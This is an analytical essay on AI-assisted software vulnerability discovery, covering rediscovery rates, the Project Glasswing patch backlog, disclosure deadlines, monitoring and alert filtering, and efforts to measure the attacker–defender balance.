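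Suppose a program has 100 easy vulnerabilities and 900 hard ones. Two people search independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding any given easy one and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. Each finds about 59, and they have about 25 in common. So each person finds about 43% of what the other finds, even though each finds only about 6% of all the vulnerabilities.

Simon could therefore be right that searchers tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla could still be right that searching barely reduces the total. Rescorla suggests in his paper that people may rediscover the obvious vulnerabilities and find very few of the many others. A defender that finds the easy ones still removes much of what a similar attacker would have used, but an attacker with a better tool can turn to the other 900.

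### How fast new code adds vulnerabilities

Later versions introduced 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities in the first OpenBSD study. A fair comparison of old and new code must allow people the same amount of time to search each, so Ozment and Schechter count the vulnerabilities reported within four years of each release. By this measure, version 2.3 had 5.8 vulnerabilities per million lines. The code that developers added or changed in the next seven versions had 36 in 5.8 million lines, or about 6.2 per million.

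New code was therefore about as vulnerable as old code, even in a project that put security first. The figure for new code may be too low, because the method counted some renamed files as new lines. The figure also varied widely, from zero in version 2.8 to 21 per million lines in version 2.4. Version 2.4 added encryption software, which may have attracted more searchers. Shi and colleagues found similar swings over 22 years and concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. The programs improved overall because people kept fixing existing code.

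At a rate of about six vulnerabilities per million lines of new code, the number of new vulnerabilities depends on how much code developers write. OpenBSD's developers added or changed an average of 0.8 million lines per version and released two versions a year, which gives about ten new vulnerabilities a year. If AI helped them write three times as much code of the same quality, they would introduce about 30 a year.

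It is uncertain whether AI-written code will be of the same quality. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects people to have AI write programs on demand, sometimes for a single use. He says such programs are generally full of vulnerabilities today, partly because the people requesting them don't understand security. Outside attackers will often have no copy of the code to study, and they will have little time to attack a program that lasts a day. But some of these programs will stay in use for years or end up in shared libraries.

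AI could also reduce the number of new vulnerabilities if developers use it to search their code before release. Chauvin expects new code to ship largely free of vulnerabilities once this becomes normal. Schneier is more cautious about the near term but thinks new software could eventually have none that are easy to find.

### What AI-assisted searches have found

Most of the early evidence on AI-assisted searching comes from people who own the software or built the tools. For example, Mozilla itself counted the 271 vulnerabilities that an AI search found in Firefox 150. Over the nine years that Shi and colleagues studied, people found about 181 Firefox vulnerabilities a year, so the AI search found roughly as many as people had found every eighteen months. The two counts may follow different rules for what gets a separate entry. Even so, Firefox clearly still contained many vulnerabilities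 that a new tool could find, although Mozilla had long paid outsiders to report them. Mozilla's count doesn't show how many a second search would find.

In one case, a bug in OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years. Niels Provos added the code containing it in November 1998, and it let an attacker crash the system. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found it on 7 April 2026. The bug was in the code for almost all of the first OpenBSD study and throughout the later one, but neither study could include it in its count because nobody had found it yet. Human reviewers had missed it even though the project is known for careful review. They had also missed old flaws in OpenSSH, the project's remote-login program, that Rescorla mentioned in 2004.

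Provos then reproduced the discovery with three other models. Two were from Anthropic, and the third was GLM 5.1, a Z.AI model that anyone can download. He used IronCurtain, his own framework for guiding models through a search, and estimates that checking a piece of software costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. He concludes that defenders should assume attackers can search for vulnerabilities as well as defenders can.

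This suggests that different models can find the same vulnerability, which would increase overlap. But it is weak evidence of how often they do, because Provos wrote the bug and knew it was there when he ran the other models. A better test would give several models the same code, which wasn't chosen for a known bug, and compare everything they found.

A report about dnsmasq, a program that handles addresses on many home and office networks, comes closer. OpenAI's Codex Security tool reportedly flagged the vulnerable code behind four of six vulnerabilities that dnsmasq's developers later fixed. That would be a high overlap, although the flaws may have been easy to find, and the figure doesn't include anything else the tool found.

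Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If the true share is 75%, there are a third as many still hidden as already found. He has invited others in the field to give their own estimates.

### A shrinking stock or a larger one than expected?

Chauvin thinks the recent burst of discoveries comes from clearing a backlog. Until now, both sides have searched sparsely, because skilled people are scarce and setting up fuzzing takes a lot of work. Nobody had looked for vulnerabilities in most of the programs that Mythos reviewed, so it could find many easy ones. He also thinks severe vulnerabilities are usually easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code. On this view, no later model will find as many old vulnerabilities as Mythos did, and attackers will slowly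 run out of zero-days.

The same burst could mean that earlier searchers had badly underestimated how many vulnerabilities there were, and that each better tool will find some that the last one couldn't. The failed estimates for OpenBSD and the 27-year-old bug both fit this reading. Chauvin himself names some kinds of flaw that may be harder to see in the code, including race conditions, which appear only when events happen in a particular order, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Schneier lists the number of vulnerabilities, and whether AI will find the subtle ones, among the main unknowns.

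Falling yields from one tool aren't enough to determine how many vulnerabilities a program has. Suppose each scan has a 50% chance of finding each vulnerability the tool can reach, and the developers fix whatever it finds. The table compares a program with 100 vulnerabilities, all of which the tool can reach, and one with 400, of which it can reach only 100. After three scans, the developers switch to a new tool that can reach every vulnerability, again with a 50% chance of finding each.

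| Scan | Found if there are 100 | Found if there are 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool, first scan | 50 | 50 |
| Old tool, second scan | 25 | 25 |
| Old tool, third scan | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| New tool | 6 | 156 |

The programs look identical until the new tool arrives. The informative test is therefore to run each new model, with a similar budget, on the same code, changed only to fix everything the previous models found. The stock of vulnerabilities is probably close to exhausted if several new models in a row find very little, but not if each one finds as many as the last.

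The age of newly discovered vulnerabilities would also help show how many are left. Once developers have fixed the old ones, most discoveries should be in recent code. If AI tools keep finding severe flaws that are ten or twenty years old in programs they have already searched thoroughly, many remain.

Two teams that search without seeing each other's results can also estimate the total. If each finds 50 vulnerabilities and 25 are the same, each has found half of the other's, which suggests that each has found about half of the total and that there are about 100. This works only if the teams' results are independent and all the vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 900 hard ones, the method would give about 139 instead of 1,000. Teams that use the same AI model could make an even larger error, so they should use tools that differ as much as possible.

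Researchers could check a guess like 70% to 80% by planting their own vulnerabilities. If they hide 20 in a program and a tool finds 15, it has probably found about three quarters of the real ones, provided the planted ones are equally hard to find.

None of these tests shows whether defenders are finding the vulnerabilities that attackers use. To find out, researchers could collect zero-days from real attacks and run a defender's tool on the software as it was before each attack, without any hints about where the flaw is. The attacks would need to have happened after the AI model's training data ended, since that data might otherwise include descriptions of the flaws. If the tool found 80% of the vulnerabilities, a defender that had used it in time could have prevented most of the attacks. If it found only 5%, it could be finding hundreds of other vulnerabilities while missing most of the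 ones attackers use.

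## How much defenders can patch and monitor in practice

A defender that finds the right vulnerabilities still has to patch or monitor them. The models take its capacity to do so as given, but records of real patches and intrusions give some idea of how large that capacity is.

Much of the recent evidence on repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities itself and publishes counts of what happened to the findings. These counts are relevant to the patching game because they measure repair capacity.

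### From a finding to a patch

Anthropic's models produce a candidate vulnerability. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code. The maintainers write and release a patch. Some candidates go straight to the maintainers, who sometimes ask for this.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 75 patches for 530 reports of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Across all severities, Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports from Anthropic's public dashboard. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 629 patches for 5,087 reports.

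| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six and confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers had responded to 71% of the reports they received.

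The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over this period, maintainers released about 100 patches a month while Anthropic sent them about 650 reports a month. If a single team handled every repair, its backlog would grow without limit at these rates, as in the queue that Cosandal and colleagues model. But the reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, so some projects may have cleared their queues while others fell far behind.

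In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, it might have missed patches released without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the first reason could no longer fully explain the low number. Even if all 629 patches were for reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no patch more than five months later. The true share could be lower because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

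### Why another count is much lower

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes. It says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and November but recorded just 15 more fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the same total.

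These figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's total rose much more, from the 421 patches that VulnCheck noted in September to 629 in November. A finding's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure window closes, which might explain part of the difference. The ledger's increase of only 15 fixes is therefore probably a poor measure of how much maintainers repaired.

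The dashboard still supports VulnCheck's broader complaint. By September, Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its 26,153 candidates. By November, the number of reports had roughly doubled, but patches had risen by only half.

VulnCheck also points to a jump in duplicates, from two to about 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the same vulnerabilities while Anthropic's reports wait. This doesn't fit Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, by VulnCheck's September count, are better evidence of rediscovery. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, describes another example, an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, found and fixed well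 before Anthropic reported it.

Both counts of patches depend on Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the project's success. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that something about the data seemed "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details. Each entry in the ledger contains a hash, a short code calculated from the description of the finding. Anyone can later use it to confirm that Anthropic didn't change the description, but not that a maintainer fixed the flaw.

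### How long a patch takes

Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. The project has few patches, and an average of this kind normally includes only patched bugs, so it can make patching look faster than it is. Suppose a maintainer received ten reports 60 days ago, fixed two of them after 14 days and hasn't fixed the rest. The average time to a patch is 14 days, even though the other eight bugs have been open for 60.

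Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Several said they were severely short of capacity, partly because other people were also sending them many poor-quality, AI-generated reports.

Companies that own their code should patch faster, since they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and proposing fixes, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. One release from Palo Alto Networks, one of the firms Anthropic mentions, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

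Yet companies also find far more than they fix. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code added another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for the two groups combined.

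That is about 7%, similar to the share for open-source reports in May. The comparison is rough, because one patch can fix several vulnerabilities and the partner data come from only 33 organisations. About three quarters of the vulnerabilities were also below high severity, and a company may sensibly patch many of those later. Still, owning the code doesn't seem to be enough for a company to patch vulnerabilities as fast as an AI search finds them.

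In August, Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security. According to TNW (2026), the fund will support patching, automated scanning and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. If maintainers can spend the credits only on AI models, they will help with writing patches but won't directly provide more people to review them.

### The work of checking reports

Even a false report takes up repair capacity, because someone has to check it. Severity ratings can also be wrong. By May, people had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were actually high or critical. A maintainer who started with the findings rated most serious would have spent more than a third of that effort on findings that were less urgent or not real.

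The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience with OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. They had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports they had assessed.

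The outside firms' 94% could still be right, because they count a bug as real even if it lies outside what a project tries to protect against, whereas curl's developers were deciding whether each report described a vulnerability. The reports in the two groups had also gone through different checks, and 25 reports from one project is a small sample. But the maintainer's standard matters more for repair capacity. If each report takes two hours to assess, curl's developers spent 50 hours to learn of six minor vulnerabilities.

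Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report bugs, and that it has more confirmed bugs than it has been able to pass on. When it skips the review, maintainers receive reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves. Unreviewed reports made up 63% of the total in November.

### A shorter deadline for publication

Anthropic has allowed maintainers 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details. For vulnerabilities it reports from January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for serious ones and 45 days for less serious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that AI speeds up repairs and makes it more likely that someone else will find the same vulnerability while it is still secret.

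The strength of this argument depends on the rediscovery rate. At 20% a year, the top of the range in the earlier studies, the chance that someone else finds a given vulnerability is 5.4% within 90 days and 1.8% within 30. Publishing after 30 days instead of 90 would then expose every vulnerability that is still unpatched to avoid a further risk of less than 4%. If AI has raised the chance of rediscovery within 90 days to 50%, the chance within 30 is about 21%, and waiting longer becomes much harder to justify.

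A deadline can also encourage maintainers to work faster, but only if they have time to spare. Suppose a project can fix ten serious vulnerabilities a month and receives 30 at once. It can fix them all before a 90-day disclosure deadline, but with a 30-day deadline it will fix only ten in time, and the other 20 will become public without a patch.

Anthropic can avoid this by sending ten reports a month, and it says it will keep agreeing on a workable rate with maintainers before sending large batches. Anthropic then holds the reports on the other 20 vulnerabilities, and the project is no closer to fixing them. An attacker can find those vulnerabilities in the project's code just as easily as if the maintainer had the reports.

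The 90-day deadline has been flexible in practice. Garrity noted in June that ten undisclosed findings had already passed it. In November, Anthropic was still holding serious reports that were past the deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. It also plans to negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new deadlines don't cover unreviewed AI findings, such as those from OSS Scanner.

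### From a released patch to a protected machine

Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched once maintainers release a fix, and notes that a release doesn't guarantee wide installation. A single fix can matter to one company or to millions of people. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) reports that the log4j vulnerability discovered in 2021 affected hundreds of millions of devices. A count of patched vulnerabilities would include it once, whether a tenth of those devices had the fix or all of them did.

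Healey quotes research suggesting that attackers have the advantage until a patch comes out, and that defenders then gain it during an initial rush to install the patch. As that effort fades, attackers regain the advantage against machines that are still unpatched.

A recent campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers, suggests that users may have little time to patch. Cosandal and colleagues cite a report that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out attacks on recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The attacker was running its own commands on a real victim's system in under four hours, and went on to compromise at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

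Maintainers normally write the patch before the public learns of the vulnerability, so comparing these four hours with Anthropic's two weeks to a patch would be misleading. The attacker's time matters mainly in comparison with the time defenders take to install the patch. Even a business that installs every update within 14 days could be exposed for nearly all of that time to an attacker who is ready four hours after disclosure.

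Attackers don't pursue every vulnerability as they did in the PaperCut case. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This might mean that most were of little use to attackers, that users patched in time, or that nobody noticed the attacks. The result is weak evidence about the thousands of findings that remain secret, because many don't have a patch yet.

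### How soon defenders notice an intruder

A basic measure of monitoring is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Healey reports that this time fell sharply. In 2016, defenders took months or longer to detect nearly 70% of breaches and days or less to detect about 25%. By 2020, the two percentages had swapped.

But Healey thinks the change probably reflects the rise of ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. To collect a ransom, they have to tell the victim about the attack. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose ransomware accounts for 10 of 100 breaches in the first year and 64 of 100 in the second, and that victims notice all the ransomware within days but only one in six of the other breaches.

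| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, noticed within days | 10 | 64 |
| Other breaches, noticed within days | 15 of 90 | 6 of 36 |
| Total noticed within days | 25% | 70% |

The total changes almost exactly as the real figures did, even though the defenders are no better at monitoring. The right input for the monitoring game is the middle row, the chance of noticing an attacker who is trying to hide. Detection-time figures also leave out undiscovered breaches.

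Faster detection may not be enough if attackers also speed up. Healey notes that criminal groups were taking substantially less time to "break out" from the first machine they entered and reach the rest of a company's network. If a company cuts its detection time from ten days to two while attackers cut their break-out time from three days to one, the company still detects them a day after they break out.

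These figures mix cases from the two games. Some intruders enter through a vulnerability that the company knew about and couldn't patch, as in the monitoring game. Others use a vulnerability that the company should have patched months earlier, or only a stolen password.

A defender that can't patch may also not know what to monitor. Anthropic reports vulnerabilities to maintainers in private, so a hospital running the affected program usually hears nothing until a patch or the details come out. Most of the 4,460 reports without a patch probably describe weaknesses that users of the affected programs can't fix or monitor directly. Secrecy also hides these weaknesses from attackers, but it won't stop an attacker who finds one independently.

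### Does automation add attention or only alerts?

An AI tool can help a security team by sorting its alerts, but it can also add to the team's work by producing more of them. In an invented example, a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of which come from real attacks. It has time to investigate 100, which it picks at random. An automatic filter removes 95% of the harmless alerts but also 10% of the real ones.

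| | Alerts left after filtering | Investigations a day | Chance of catching a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Filter | 509 | 100 | 18% |
| Filter, ten times as many alerts | 5,009 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Filter, ten times as many alerts and investigations | 5,009 | 1,000 | 18% |

At first, the team would need to investigate about 1,800 alerts a day to do as well without the filter. But if a new detection tool then produces ten times as many alerts for the same ten attacks, the filter loses nearly all of its benefit. The scale of the example is plausible, since the hospital that Yan and colleagues studied had even more alerts a day.

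The filter's mistakes matter more as the team's capacity grows. With 100 investigations a day, the team misses most attacks anyway. If it could investigate every alert that gets through the filter, it would catch 90% of attacks and miss only those the filter wrongly removed. An attacker who learned which kinds of alert the filter removes could escape detection much more than 10% of the time by using only attacks that trigger those alerts. Occasional random checks of the discarded alerts would make this riskier for the attacker.

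A trial of automated sorting should therefore report how many real attacks the tool discards and how much human checking remains. The number of alerts it closes doesn't measure either of these, and neither does a success story. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This shows that AI can contribute to monitoring as well as discovery. To know whether it left the bank's staff with less to check, one would also need to know how many honest transfers it flagged and how many frauds it missed.

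Curl's developers faced the same problem in repair. An AI tool searched the code without using any of their time, but they then had to assess its reports. The tool would have added to their capacity only if checking those reports took less work than finding the same six vulnerabilities another way.

### Protection that needs neither a patch nor a watcher

Provos thinks defenders can't win by patching faster, because spending more on AI immediately increases vulnerability discovery but doesn't make users install patches sooner. He recommends controls that block a step many attacks depend on, whichever vulnerability the attacker has found.

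He gives three main examples. Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful. A ban on unapproved outgoing connections stops a compromised server from downloading the attacker's next tool, a step he says was necessary in every log4j attack that mattered. A list of permitted programs prevents an employee from running a fake "diagnostic tool" for someone posing as technical support.

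He analyzed public breach reports and found that these three controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents. If they eliminated the same share of vulnerabilities, a defender with 30 to watch would have about ten left. For a defender with three perfect watchers, that reduction would lower an attacker's chance of success from 90% to 70%. The defender would need nine watchers to get the same result by monitoring alone.

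That is probably too optimistic. "Impeded" doesn't mean stopped, and attackers who kept running into the controls would look for ways around them. Someone also has to set up the controls and maintain their lists of exceptions. Provos argues that one engineer with AI can now do most of the work that used to take several specialists, but this is his professional judgement and he hasn't tested it.

Still, both games leave out this option. They let a defender close or watch a vulnerability, but not make it less valuable. In the game with unequal values, a vulnerability's value might fall from 8 to 3 once the intruder can no longer download anything. The defender could then watch other vulnerabilities instead.

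### Which side is gaining across the internet?

Most figures on security describe one company or one product. Healey's 2021 article proposes ways to measure the balance between attackers and defenders across the whole internet. These include how many zero-days attackers use and how long each lasts, the profits of cybercrime, how long defenders take to detect and remove intruders, and how hard it is to patch vulnerabilities compared with exploiting them.

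Some of these measures are hard to interpret on their own. If investigators find more zero-days in use, attackers may have more of them, or investigators may have become better at detecting them. A rise in attackers' profits is easier to interpret, but it can result from a change outside security. Healey attributes much of the growth in ransomware to cryptocurrencies, which made it easier to collect payment.

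*Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) describes a framework by Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts measures into threat (what attackers do), vulnerability (the weaknesses they could use) and consequence (the harm that results). Healey and Jain relied on figures that organisations such as Verizon, Mandiant, IBM and the FBI already publish, and looked for trends instead of exact values.

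They found that defenders were doing better than people tend to think. Measures of threat and vulnerability had improved substantially, but measures of consequence had not. They attribute this to better defences driving out weaker attackers and leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". For example, if the number of criminal groups halves but the average group does twice as much damage, the threat looks smaller while the total harm stays the same.

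This is only a first attempt, and it dates from July 2025, well before Mythos Preview, so it can't show how AI discovery on that scale has affected the balance between attackers and defenders. Companies that publish security figures draw mainly on their own customers and cases, so a trend can appear simply because those have changed. The measures also don't separate the patching game from the monitoring game, because a fall in successful attacks could come from faster patching, closer monitoring or controls like those Provos recommends.

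Healey and Jain plan to build a fuller catalogue of measures and to encourage companies to report them in the same form every year. For the two games, the most useful addition would be a record of what the victim knew before each breach. If the victim had never found the vulnerability, better discovery might have helped. If the vulnerability was waiting for a patch, the victim was limited by how much it could repair, or by how much it could monitor if the vulnerability was already listed for monitoring.
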